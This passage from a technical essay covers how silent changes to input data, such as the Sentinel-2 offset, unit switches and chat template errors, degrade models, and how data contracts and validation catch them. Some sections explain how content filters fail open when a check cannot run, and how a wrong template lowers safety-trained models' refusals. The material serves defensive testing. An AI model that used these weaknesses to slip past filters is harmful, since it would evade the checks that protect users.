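A green field might have true values of 3,000 in near-infrared and 500 in red, giving an index of 2,500 / 3,500, or 0.71. After the change, the stored values are 4,000 and 1,500. The offset cancels out in the subtraction but adds 2,000 to the sum. A program that still reads the values in the old way therefore gets 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45, and the field seems to have lost much of its vegetation overnight. The table adds two more surfaces with invented values.

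| Surface | True near-infrared | True red | Correct index | Index read the old way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green field | 3,000 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Dark forest | 1,500 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Bare soil | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

All the wrong values lie between −1 and 1, where the index normally falls, so a range check would accept them. The darker the surface, the more a fixed offset distorts its index. The forest's correct index is higher than the field's, but the misread values reverse the order. Changing the threshold can't correct this reversal, so the program has to subtract the 1,000 offset before calculating the index.

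### Why the announcement was not enough

ESA published the details of its Sentinel-2 processing baseline update on 29 September 2021 and planned to make the change on 26 October. Staff at CESBIO, a French laboratory that works with the images, had already warned that they would struggle to adapt their software in time, as *Turbulences ahead for Sentinel-2 users* (2021) shows. ESA then postponed the change to 15 November and later to January. It explained in *Copernicus Sentinel-2 processing baseline update postponed to January 2022* (2021) that it wanted to help users adapt their own processing. In *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* (2021), Copernicus Australasia, an Australian distributor of the images, warned of a "high risk" to its users' processing.

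ESA also released sample files. In the forum thread *Major Upgrade of Sentinel-2 Data Products in October* (2021), a user had asked for some to "check whether things do not fall over". That is a sensible way to test the update's changes to the format of some accompanying files, but it would not have detected the offset, because the offset does not make software crash.

Some users noticed the change only when their results looked odd. In *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, a forum thread hosted by the image distributor Sentinel Hub, one user reported much lower vegetation indices from 25 January onwards and then realised that they had not applied the offset. In *Sentinel-2 MSI Level-1c Band 10 values*, another user, ander, discovered the offset late because it was less visible in bands other than Band 10. Band 10 is used to detect thin, high cloud and has very low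 values over clear ground, so an extra 1,000 stands out there, but in a bright band it looks like a slightly brighter scene.

Whether users had to do anything depended on where they got the images. Sentinel Hub removed the offset by default for customers of its own service, so their values stayed the same. But the company also pointed users to a store of unaltered copies of the original files, which included the offset. Two teams could therefore download the same image and get values that differed by 1,000.

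ESA later reprocessed its whole archive, so an image taken in 2018 may now contain the offset too, and its date is not enough to tell. In *Get Sentinel-2 Reflectance values from DN for mosaicking*, a thread on ESA's forum, eoasker asked whether to apply the offset when combining images from 2018 to 2023. A reply explained that this depends on the version of the processing software, which ESA records in each image's metadata. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps with machine learning, gives the same advice and adds that users must not remove the offset again if their platform has already done so. It warns that a mistake in either direction "produces no error", "only a shifted input distribution".

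Removing the offset twice is an easy mistake. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user asks whether a program is subtracting the offset from images whose supplier has already subtracted it.

How much a wrong conversion harms a model depends on the model's training. *PRUE* (2026), a paper on mapping farm field boundaries, proposes a way to measure this. Developers run the model on the same images several times, first with the conversion used in training and then with plausible alternatives, such as leaving out the offset or dividing by 3,000. The average absolute change in accuracy shows how sensitive the model is. In the paper's tests of brightness changes, the starting model's overlap with the true field areas, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.05. After the model was trained on images with randomly varied brightness and size, the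 overlap changed by 0.03. Such a model may work nearly as well when the offset is left out, whereas a simple rule based on the vegetation index would not.

### Unaligned values in the TerraMesh training set

The offset also appears in training data. *TerraMesh* (Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 9 million samples for training general-purpose models of satellite images, including TerraMind. The collection's Sentinel-2 images come from two existing datasets that used different providers, and most date from 2019 to 2023. The collection therefore includes images from before and after the change, and the team had to convert them to one scale.

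In February 2026, Nils Lehmann of the Technical University of Munich reported in *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh* that the dataset's image values drop sharply in late January 2022. Lehmann had become suspicious because the training error of a new model kept fluctuating and the model did worse than expected on another dataset. The later images averaged about 720 to 970 lower than the earlier ones, depending on the band. Some of the later values were as low as −1,000, although the documentation gave a range of 0 to 10,000.

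The later values are nearly 1,000 too low, which suggests that the offset was subtracted twice, perhaps once by an image provider and once when the builders assembled the collection. The later values would be about 1,000 higher than the earlier ones if the builders had left the offset in, and the two groups would roughly match if they had subtracted it once. This is an inference from the numbers, and nobody has documented a double subtraction.

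The averages are better evidence of a double subtraction than the minimum values are, because a single subtraction also turns an empty pixel, stored as 0, into −1,000. Differences in place and season between the earlier and later images are unlikely to have lowered every band by a similar amount. Lehmann's repair, which adds 1,000 to the later images, is also consistent with a double subtraction.

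A user could not have settled the question from the documentation. In one version of their paper, Blumenstiel and colleagues say they added 1,000 to the images from before 2022. In a later version, which Lehmann quotes, they say they subtracted 1,000 from the later images instead. Either step would align the two groups if the images arrived in the form ESA now issues, but the resulting scales would differ by 1,000.

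Lehmann suspects that models trained on the mixed values perform worse on consistently processed images, but the one experiment so far does not support this. In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model that compresses and reconstructs satellite images, one on part of TerraMesh as published and another on corrected values. They found no statistically significant difference between the two. With the correction, the quality of reconstructed Sentinel-2 images fell from 42.8 to 37.6 decibels on a standard measure where higher is better, while the quality of coarse images sharpened using the model rose slightly, from 21.6 to 22.2. Reconstruction of radar images also got worse, although the correction did not change the radar data, so part of these differences probably comes from chance variation between training runs. The experiment did not include TerraMind,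 so the effect on that model remains unknown.

Blumenstiel and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to label their images with two older models, one for land cover and one for tree height. The first predicted snow and ice in deserts, and the second predicted many negative tree heights. The developers had trained these models on Sentinel-2 images from 2019 and 2020 respectively, and ESA had since changed its processing in several ways. When Blumenstiel and colleagues compared the original training images with newly processed versions, they found large differences in reflectance. They think these might explain the errors, though atmospheric differences between seasons and years could also have contributed. Adding a fixed offset or rescaling the values did not remove the false predictions. A third model, which detects clouds, worked well on images from all years and sources,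 possibly because its developers had trained it on varied datasets.

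## Working out which input changes could make a model unsafe

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to the harm it does. Leest and colleagues simulated twelve weeks of use at their music service and added five faults to the data. In week 6, the join that supplies customer profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped the model only a little, and less than repairing a changed list of payment types. In week 9, repairing amounts of money that had switched units would have helped by far the most.

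The dangerous faults also differ between models. When Leest and colleagues predicted which subscribers would leave, missing values changed the F1 score by 0.033 on average, and altered codes, scales and limits changed it by 0.016. When they predicted how long trips would take, altered codes, scales and limits changed R², the share of the variation that a model explains, by 0.69, while missing values changed it by only 0.07. Shankar and colleagues report that each pipeline at Meta tolerates a different amount of corruption. Developers therefore have to test each model separately.

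### Replaying changes on stored inputs

To find out which input changes could make a model unsafe, developers can alter real past inputs as a supplier might, replay them through the model and see which decisions change. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes such a test on data from the news site MSN. It replaced 20 percent of users' browsing histories with default values, a failure the developers had met in practice.

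Developers first list the model's inputs and everyone who handles each one before it reaches the model. For the kidney model, the list includes the analyser's manufacturer, the laboratory, the database team and the programmers who compute the ratio. Developers then note the changes each of these suppliers could plausibly make. Nobody can foresee every cause, and few people would have predicted that a change of permissions would duplicate Cloudflare's features. But the effects on the data vary much less than the causes. Values go missing, arrive late, arrive twice, change scale or turn into a default, and developers can reproduce each of these effects without knowing what might cause it.

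Developers should simulate each change at the point where it would really happen. When the laboratory switches units, only the newest creatinine value changes at first, so a tester who converts both values leaves their ratio unchanged and wrongly concludes that the model is safe. To imitate a stalled update, Leest and colleagues replace each customer's activity figures with those from an older snapshot, which makes them out of date by a realistic amount.

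The choice of which records to alter also matters. If only one clinic gets a new analyser, only that clinic's patients receive altered values, and those patients may be sicker than average. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool that injects errors into a table, can spread them at random or make them depend on another column or on the value itself. One of its errors multiplies a number by 10, as if somebody had recorded the wrong unit.

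The stored records should be recent, or weighted to resemble current users. In week 9 of the music example, a replay on records from earlier users estimated that fixing the money units would make the model slightly worse. After Leest and colleagues weighted the records to match current users, the replay correctly ranked this repair first but still underestimated its benefit. They assumed engineers had identified every fault, so a replay of a real incident will probably be less accurate.

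The last step is to rank the changes by how much harm the altered decisions would cause. The table gives invented results from the kidney model for 10,000 patients from one month. Before any change, the model misses 100 cases of kidney failure and raises 700 false alerts. The hospital judges one missed case to be as bad as 50 false alerts.

| Change | Missed cases | False alerts | Added harm per month | Time until noticed | Total added harm |
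|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value arrives in micromoles | 0 | 9,600 | 3,900 | 1 day | 130 |
| Look-back shortened to a week | 160 | 600 | 2,900 | 6 months | 17,400 |
| Analyser reads 1.1 instead of 1.2 | 130 | 560 | 1,360 | 6 months | 8,160 |
| Blood pressure missing for half the patients | 104 | 710 | 210 | 1 month | 210 |

The added harm is 50 times the change in missed cases plus the change in false alerts. For the shortened look-back, this gives 50 × 60 − 100 = 2,900. The unit change does the most harm per month but the least in total, because nurses who receive an alert for every patient will complain the same day. The weight of 50 is a judgement that doctors may disagree about, but even with a weight of 10, the shortened look-back ranks first and the recalibrated analyser second. A hospital should also consider how likely each change is, which it can partly learn from a supplier's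 past behaviour.

### Why a drop in alerts is worse than a rise

A safety filter might score every message and block those above a fixed threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the filter blocks 5 percent of messages, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average score. An upstream change that raises every score by half a standard deviation would reduce that distance to 1.145, and the filter would block 12.6 percent of messages. A change that lowers every score by the same amount would increase the distance to 2.145, and the filter would block only 1.6 percent.

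Now suppose that 1,000 in every million messages are harmful, and that their scores have the same spread but average one standard deviation above the threshold.

| Shift in scores | Messages blocked per million | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50,000 | 159 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | about 126,000 | 67 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | about 16,000 | 309 |

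After the upward shift, the filter blocks another 76,000 messages, nearly all of them harmless, and their senders will complain. The downward shift is more dangerous, as with mammogram scores, because it nearly doubles the number of harmful messages that get through and leads to fewer complaints than before.

A team whose filter suddenly blocks two-thirds fewer messages may wrongly conclude that its users are behaving better. Checking a sample of the blocked messages would reinforce the mistake, because the share that are harmful rises from under 2 percent to about 4 percent. The evidence that the filter is failing is in the messages it let through, which reviewers rarely check.

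Real scores seldom follow a bell curve. Many models score most cases close to 0 and a few close to 1, so a small shift may change very few decisions. A replay doesn't require assuming a bell curve, because it counts the decisions that change.

### The same unit error in two kinds of model

A creatinine concentration of one milligram per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre. A model's response to a switch between these units depends on how it turns numbers into scores. Two simpler kidney models that use the creatinine value itself instead of a ratio can serve as examples.

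A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight for creatinine is 0.2, a value of 1.2 contributes 0.24 to the score. After the switch the value is 106 and contributes 21.2. On a scale that should run from 0 to 1, anybody who looks at the score will see that something is wrong. (Logistic regression, a common variant, squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. It would give almost every patient a score near 1, which is less absurd but still conspicuous.)

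A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether creatinine is above 1.5, and the next whether the patient is over 65. Each combination of answers leads to a score, usually the share of patients in the training data with the same answers who went on to have kidney failure.

| Branch | 65 or younger | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine up to 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Creatinine above 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

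After the switch to micromoles, only patients with a true creatinine below 0.017 milligrams per decilitre would stay in the lower branch, and healthy people have far more than that. Nearly everyone therefore goes down the high branch and scores 0.18 or 0.41. The tree can only return scores from its table, and it gave both of these to real patients before the switch, so a check on the range of scores would catch the linear model's error but miss this one. With an alert threshold of 0.30, the hospital would get an alert for every patient over 65 and none for anybody younger.

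The reverse switch is worse because the alerts stop while the scores still look normal. A tree trained on micromoles would test whether creatinine is above 133, which equals 1.5 milligrams. If values then arrive in milligrams, a patient with severe kidney failure and a creatinine of 6 goes down the low branch with everyone else.

### Failing open and failing closed

Programmers have to decide what a system does when a value is missing or a check cannot run. A safety filter fails open if it then lets everything through, and it fails closed if it blocks everything. Programmers often don't make this choice deliberately. It follows from the default value they picked to keep the software running.

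The effect of a default value depends on which end of the scale means danger. At Cloudflare, a score of zero meant a bot, so customers' blocking rules blocked traffic when the score defaulted to zero. In a filter where a high score means danger, the same default would let every message through. Defaults for single features work the same way. If a program replaces a missing creatinine value with the average, 0.9, a patient whose blood test was lost looks healthy.

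Some commercial filters fail open by design. According to Microsoft, if the content filter for its hosted language models is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the status code 200, which means success, and an error message in a separate field shows that the filter did not run. An application that checks only the status code will treat the unfiltered text as filtered.

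OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software, which adds safety checks around a language model, describes a similar default. If a check fails to run, for instance because of an invalid model name in its settings, the software reports that the check was not triggered and continues. So if a supplier retires the model a check depends on, the check could stop working without anyone editing the application. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", though it fails open. Developers can choose a "fail-secure" mode that raises an error instead.

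These defaults are defensible because a filter that blocks everything when it fails also takes down every system behind it. Blocking can also be dangerous, for example if a filter on a medical chat service stops a patient from describing an overdose. For many systems, the best option is a separate "not checked" state that sends the case to a person or a simpler backup rule. A team can test the effect of any choice by setting each input to its default in all stored records and counting how many decisions change in each direction.

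### Chat templates

The formatting of the text is one more input to a language model, and developers easily overlook it. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are numbered pieces such as words and parts of words, and the model continues the resulting sequence. A chat template turns a conversation into one such sequence by inserting markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies.

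Every model depends on its input having the markers used in its training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running models, compares two models built from the same base model. One needs a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other needs a label with the speaker's role before every message. With the wrong markers, either model would do drastically worse, but the text would still be a valid sequence of tokens and no program would report an error.

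Smaller mistakes also do damage. Some tokenisers add markers for the beginning and end of a text even though the template has usually inserted them already, and the duplicates hurt the model's performance. Many templates end with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents a case of this last mistake. vLLM is a program for running language models, and the post's author used it to test Kimi K2, a model from the company Moonshot AI, on 4,000 requests. Many of the requests called for a tool call, in which the model asks a program to do something such as run a search. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls. On vLLM it made 218, and 3,705 requests simply ended with ordinary text.

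The main cause was a security measure in vLLM, which passes a setting to a template only if the template's code lists it explicitly. Kimi's code accepted the setting for the opening marker through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM discarded it without a warning. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template, which expected plain text, printed the list's code into the conversation. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000.

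Templates have since become more complicated. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the newer model's template is a full program that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM has written its own versions in two programming languages, so several pieces of code must now produce the same tokens.

A wrong template can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as well as making its answers worse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DeShortcut-Align* that the refusals of safety-trained reasoning models depend partly on the template, and that the models' safety scores fall substantially when it is missing. A developer who tests only the quality of the answers could miss this drop in safety.

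### How much formatting matters

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The gap between the best and worst characters was 18 to 29 percentage points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. A Llama model with about nine times as many parameters as the small Llama was no more robust. These gaps are the worst case, though. GPT-4o averaged 69 percent across all the characters, much closer to its best score of 79 than to its worst of 33.

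Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. A program that accepts only one form of answer counts a correct answer in another form as wrong. The researchers put the same questions to seven models in 12 wordings. On a science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the wordings was 0.28 when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers.

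This is a good argument about what models know, but it is less reassuring about deployed systems, where a program often reads the answer. If that program cannot find the answer, the decision is wrong or missing even though a person would have understood the text. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that, across 140,000 answers from four models, differences in accuracy between formats came largely from whether a program could extract the answer.

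Individual decisions can also change while the average stays stable. When people marked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, 73 percent of the questions got the same mark under all 12 wordings. The rest were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

Filters that are themselves language models can also change their verdicts when a text is reworded without a change of meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a test of six such filters on texts reworded in this way. Fewer than 1 percent of verdicts changed for texts the filters had confidently rated safe, but 36 to 75 percent changed for texts they had confidently rated unsafe. The second range is probably imprecise, since round figures such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest that few texts were in this group. Still, a team that adds a translation or summarising step before a filter should test the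 two together.

Newer models may do better. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which sensitivity to format shrank in more capable models but did not disappear. The models that Su and Hua tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures give a reason to test a current model but do not predict how it will behave.

A team can start a replay for a language model by checking the input tokens before running the model. The team stores a set of real requests with the exact tokens the model received. After any update to the template, the tokeniser or the software that runs the model, the team rebuilds the token sequences and compares them with the stored ones. The same messages should give the same tokens, apart from details such as the current date, so even one other difference needs an explanation. The team then runs the model on the stored requests, including some that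 the model should refuse, and counts how many it newly refuses and how many it no longer refuses.

Running the model is necessary because identical tokens do not guarantee identical behaviour. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases in which software for running language models degraded the output without raising an error. Some involved wrong chat templates, but many had causes deeper in the software. One fault in how vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 model lowered its accuracy on a standard test by nearly 30 percent, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places before they found it.

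## Writing a data contract and checking data against it

Once a team knows which input changes would do the most harm, it can write down what each input must contain and have a program check new data against that description. A data contract is a machine-readable agreement between a supplier and a user on what the data will contain and how the supplier will announce changes. *Data Contracts*, a November 2026 article on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, applies to data the kind of design programmers use for APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Programmers usually expect to warn the people who depend on an API when they change it, but people who change a database column often don't expect to warn anyone.

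### A contract for one field

The table shows a contract between the hospital's model team and its laboratory for the creatinine value in the kidney example. All the entries are invented.

| Clause | Entry for creatinine |
|---|---|
| Type | Decimal number |
| Unit | Milligrams per decilitre |
| Permitted range | 0.1 to 25 |
| Missing value | Empty means that the laboratory has no valid result; zero never means this |
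| Code list | A companion field gives the specimen as "serum" or "plasma" |
| Time reference | The time when a nurse drew the blood, in UTC |
| Instrument and software version | Analyser model A, software 4.2 |
| Owner | The laboratory's data team, with a phone number |
| Notice before a change | 30 days, with 200 samples measured under both the old and the new version |

The range can catch unit errors that change values by a large factor. If the laboratory switches to micromoles per litre, every value grows by a factor of 88.4, so any true concentration above 25 / 88.4 = 0.28 exceeds the limit, and nearly every adult has more than that. A switch from kilograms to pounds multiplies weights by only 2.2, so an 80-kilogram patient appears as 176, which is a possible weight in kilograms. To catch this, the contract needs a rule about the whole batch, for example that the median weight lies between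 60 and 100.

These rules would miss the analyser update that turned 1.2 into 1.1. Both values are ordinary, and the median would move by only about 8 percent, which a different mix of patients could also cause. The version clause can catch the update because the version number changes even when the values look normal. This works only if the laboratory sends the version with every result, as the mammography machines in Grampian stored it with every image.

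A creatinine result is a number, so it needs no code list. But the contract does list the accepted specimen types, because urine also contains creatinine, usually at much higher concentrations than blood. The time clause determines which result is newest. If the laboratory recorded the time of analysis instead of the time of collection, a sample held overnight could look newer than one drawn the next morning.

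The 200 double measurements let the hospital run its model on both the old and new values before the change happens. The hospital could not work out from a notice of new software alone how far the scores will move. If the X-ray manufacturer had supplied the same raw images in both versions, Kheiron could perhaps have calculated Mia's new threshold before the recall rate tripled.

### What the standards can express

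The Open Data Contract Standard is a shared format for such agreements. Bitol, a project of the Linux Foundation, maintains it, and the current version is 3.2.0, according to Bitol's *Open Standards for Product-Oriented Data Engineering & Management*. In the previous version, 3.1.0, part of the creatinine contract would look like this:

```yaml
- name: creatinine
  logicalType: number
  required: false
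  logicalTypeOptions:
    minimum: 0.1
    maximum: 25
  customProperties:
    - property: unit
      value: mg/dL
    - property: analyserSoftware
      value: "4.2"
```

The entries for type, range and empty values use keys that the standard defines. Bitol's *Schema*, the reference for these keys, also lists keys for text patterns and time zones, but none for a unit of measurement or an instrument's version. Both therefore go under `customProperties`, which holds anything the standard does not define. Before version 3.1.0, a supplier could write `unit: mg/dL` beside the type, because the standard allowed extra entries. Bitol explains that validators now flag such entries as errors. The standard does have a unit key for promises about service. An example in *ODCS v3.1.0 is here* (2025) sets the maximum delay at 4 and the unit at "d", for days.

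The Data Contract CLI, an open-source tool, turns parts of a contract into tests on live data. According to its guide, *Define your Schema*, it tests types, ranges, text patterns, code lists, required values and unique values, but treats descriptions and custom properties as documentation. Writing a unit in the contract therefore does not make the tool check it. To test the unit, a team has to add its own quality rule, such as a database query that computes the median.

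The table compares the standard with two other common tools. "Text" means a supplier can write the clause down, but the tool doesn't test the data against it.

| Clause | Open Data Contract Standard 3.1.0 | dbt model contract | Schema registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Machine check | Machine check | Machine check |
| Unit | Text | Text | Text |
| Permitted range | Machine check | Machine check on some databases | Depends on the schema language |
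| Missing value | Machine check for presence, text for meaning | Machine check for presence on some databases, text for meaning | Machine check for presence, text for meaning |
| Code list | Machine check | Machine check on some databases | Machine check |
| Time reference | Key for the time zone, otherwise text | Text | Text |
| Instrument and software version | Text | Text | Text |
| Owner | Named team | Outside the contract | Outside the schema |
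| Notice before a change | Version number and text | Outside the contract | Can reject an incompatible structure, but has no notice period |

Analysts use dbt to build database tables from other tables. In dbt, a "model" is a query that builds a table, not a machine learning model. According to dbt Labs' *Model contracts*, dbt checks that the query returns columns with the agreed names and types before it builds a table under contract. It then passes further constraints, such as a ban on empty values, to the database.

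Whether a contract's constraints are enforced depends on the database. Snowflake accepts a primary key, a column whose values should identify each row uniquely, but does not enforce it. Redshift does not support general check constraints. According to dbt Labs' *constraints*, users can switch off the warnings about both limitations, so a table can accumulate duplicates that its contract forbids.

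dbt contracts do not cover "sources", the raw tables that other systems load (dbt Labs' *contract* has the full list of exclusions). This is a bigger limitation for the present problem because upstream changes enter dbt through these tables, while the contracts protect people who use its output.

A schema registry stores the schemas of the messages that programs send each other through a streaming system such as Apache Kafka. When a supplier registers a new version of a schema, the registry compares it with earlier versions and can reject it if, for example, it drops a field that users still need. This blocks the change before it happens instead of alerting users afterwards. But the registry compares only structure. If a supplier changes the unit of a decimal field, the schema stays the same, so the supplier doesn't have to register a new version.

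Tools for the same standard enforce different parts of it. Docs.rs' *odcs 0.9.1* describes a program that checks whether a contract file is well formed but never looks at the data. DQX stores a contract's description without acting on it. It also reads the supplier's promise about freshness, but returns a "not implemented" error when a user tries to turn that promise into a check. *The 2026 Data Contracts Software Landscape* (Bergh, 2026) counts five open-source tools and four commercial vendors that, in October 2026, could both read and write the standard and enforce it with tests. Bergh's company, DataKitchen, makes a tool of this kind. A team can find out what its own tool enforces by deliberately violating each clause in a copy of the data and checking whether the tool reports it.

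Newer versions of the standard may close part of the gap. Data Intelligence Platform's *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1*, a preview from June 2026, describes a proposed type for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meaning of a text. The type would record which embedding model produced the numbers, so it would serve as an instrument-version clause for this one kind of data.

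### Rules that people write

Validation tools differ mainly in where their rules come from. People write the rules for Great Expectations and Amazon's Deequ. Slides on Deequ from the 2019 Berlin Buzzwords conference compare its rules to unit tests, the small automatic tests programmers write for code. Deequ turns the rules into database queries that compute figures such as the share of empty values, then applies the user's test, for example whether fewer than 2 percent are empty.

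Song and He reproduce a typical set of Deequ rules for product reviews. Each review's identifier must be unique, and the marketplace must be one of five country codes. The year must not be negative, so a year of 3 would pass this check.

Written rules are easy to discuss with a supplier, and the engineer can see from an alarm exactly which assumption failed. However, the rules take work to write and maintain. Song and He report that experts write rules only for the important columns, because a data feed can have hundreds. At Meta, Shankar and colleagues found that engineers could not keep their rules up to date as data changed and coworkers left, and that many were responsible for features somebody else had created. The work is less of a problem for the kidney model, which has perhaps a dozen inputs. A doctor and an engineer could write its rules together.

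### Rules inferred from past data

Google's TensorFlow Data Validation scans existing data and proposes a schema, which a developer reviews and corrects. The schema can specify each feature's type, the share of records that must contain it, and its permitted values. The tool then checks new batches against the schema. When a batch doesn't match, a person decides whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date.

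Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) reported in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. They credited it with finding errors early and saving engineers' time. In one product, it revealed that a text feature was in lower case when the model was in use but in mixed case in the training data. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. These are good signs, but we can't tell from them what share of faults the system misses.

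A schema inferred from faulty data treats the faulty values as valid. SystmOne's translation of diagnoses was apparently wrong from the first day, so a tool that inferred a schema from its output would have accepted the wrong values as normal. The reviewer has to compare the schema with what the data actually mean, because recent values can match the schema even when both are wrong.

Song and He showed in 2021 that inferred rules can perform badly when developers don't review them. Given a column of dates from March 2019, Google's tool produced a rule that allowed only those dates, so all the data for April would have set off alarms. On production data at Microsoft, the tool's rules raised false alarms on more than 90 percent of text columns. Rules suggested by Amazon's Deequ raised them on more than 20 percent. Google's documentation strongly advised developers to refine the suggested rules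 before using them, but the test used them unrefined. Song and He repeated the date example with the newest version in March 2021 and got the same result, but later releases may behave differently.

Auto-Validate looks for a pattern that is neither too narrow nor too broad. For a column of dates, a sensible pattern is three letters, two digits and four digits. "Mar", two digits and "2019" would be too narrow, and "any text" would be too broad to catch anything. A program has many other patterns to consider, about 3.3 billion for one simple column of dates and times. Auto-Validate narrows them down by looking at other tables. In a large company, many columns contain dates from both March and April. Auto-Validate rejects a pattern that fits only some of the values in such columns, because it is probably too narrow.

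For this evidence, Song and He collected 7 million columns from Microsoft's pipelines, and they found the resulting rules substantially more accurate than those of existing tools. However, the method suits only about half of all columns. About three-quarters of the columns contained text, and in a sample of 1,000 columns, about 67 percent of the text columns had regular, machine-generated values. The other text columns hold things like company names, which follow no pattern. The method does not work on numeric columns, where most unit errors occur, because a pattern of digits matches both 40 and 480. Tu, He and colleagues later checked numeric data at Microsoft by comparing each feed with its own history.

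### Comparing each day with earlier days

Meta's engineers also compare data with its history. Their data arrive in partitions, usually one per day. For each feature and each day, GATE, the method that Shankar and colleagues developed, stores six summary figures: the share of values that are present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and a measure of how much the distribution differs from the previous day's. It then converts each figure into a z-score:

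z = (today's figure − mean of the past 7 days) / standard deviation of the past 7 days

Suppose a feature was present in 98, 97, 98, 99, 98, 97 and 98 percent of records over the past week, and today it is present in 90 percent. An alert set at a 30 percent drop would miss such a small change. But today's figure is more than 11 standard deviations below the week's mean, so a check based on z-scores would catch it. A figure that swings widely every week would need to change much more to stand out.

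With tens of thousands of features, some will have extreme z-scores every day. GATE therefore groups features that tend to move together and averages the absolute z-scores within each group. It raises an alarm if the whole set of averages differs too much from even the most similar earlier days.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines, each with about 30 days of data from the summer of 2022 and more than 20,000 features. They counted a day as a failure if, by more than a set amount, the model's error rose, its predicted probabilities diverged from what users did, or the number of clicks fell. They set each method's alarm threshold to catch 90 percent of the failures, then measured precision, the share of alarms that fell on failure days. GATE's precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method that also compares each day with past days. The ratio was 2.9 in the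 pipeline with fewer failures and 1.3 in the other.

These figures rest on few events. In the first pipeline, failures occurred on about 5 to 10 days (17 to 33 percent), depending on how severe a failure had to be to count. The researchers could also set the threshold knowing which days had failures, whereas a team using the method has to guess it. A fall in clicks can have causes other than bad data. Still, the engineers found GATE useful in practice. One model had been doing badly for several days, and most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one odd figure. The group that GATE ranked as most abnormal contained many audio features, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

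The grouping that reduces false alarms can hide a fault in a single feature. Suppose a group has 50 features with an average absolute z-score of 0.8, and one feature breaks and its z-score jumps to 12. The group's average rises only to about 1.0. For a recommendation system this is often acceptable, because the other 49 features are similar and still carry much of the same information. Grouping would be a poor choice for creatinine in the kidney model, so creatinine needs its own rule. GATE also needs historical data, and its alarms were close to random in the first week.

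Shankar and colleagues defined failures by the model's performance, which avoided the common mistake of judging such tools by counting data errors regardless of their effect. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which repairing only well-defined errors before training did not necessarily make models more accurate. A tool can therefore find many errors without improving safety much.

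### Rules that language models write

A language model can propose rules that no scan of the data would produce, because it can interpret column names and descriptions. *From Zero to a Data Contract With Hundreds of Data Validations* (Bergh, December 2026) demonstrates this with DataKitchen's tool on Jaffle Shop, a fictional shop that dbt uses for teaching. The tool scanned six tables with 153,866 rows and generated a contract with 67 tests in about a minute. A language model then helped add 14 business rules.

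All 67 generated tests passed, as one would expect of tests derived from the same data. The results also listed 483 orders with no items. A scan is unlikely to propose that every order must contain an item, because the existing data already break that rule. A language model can propose it from a general idea of what an order is, which is an advantage in finding faults that have been there from the start, such as the one in SystmOne.

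It is also the main risk, because the general idea may be wrong for a particular business. An order without items could be a cancelled order or a gift card. The demonstration also comes from the vendor and measures speed, so it does not show how many faults such rules would catch. A team can measure that itself by running the proposed rules on past batches it believes to be sound and counting the alarms, then running them on the altered batches from its replay tests and counting the faults they miss.

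### Blocking a batch or raising an alert

When a batch breaks a rule, the software can hold it back or let it through and alert somebody. Shankar and colleagues point out that if a pipeline blocks retraining too often, an outdated model stays in use, and if it blocks too rarely, a broken model replaces a good one. In a system that makes live decisions, a blocked batch leaves the model with old values or none, so the team also has to decide whether the system should fail open or closed.

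A rough calculation helps. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm from using a bad batch until somebody has looked at it, and C the cost of holding a batch back. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > C

If a bad batch does 100 units of harm and a delay does 20, blocking does less harm on average when more than one alarm in five is real. In the kidney example, a batch in which nearly every creatinine value exceeds 25 is almost certainly wrong, so the software should block it. A slightly high median weight has many harmless explanations, so it should only trigger an alert.

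Rejecting single records is risky because extreme values can be real. A patient in severe kidney failure may have a creatinine concentration of 27. A rule that discards everything above 25 would keep that patient's record from reaching the model, and no alert would follow. A person should therefore review records that break a range rule.

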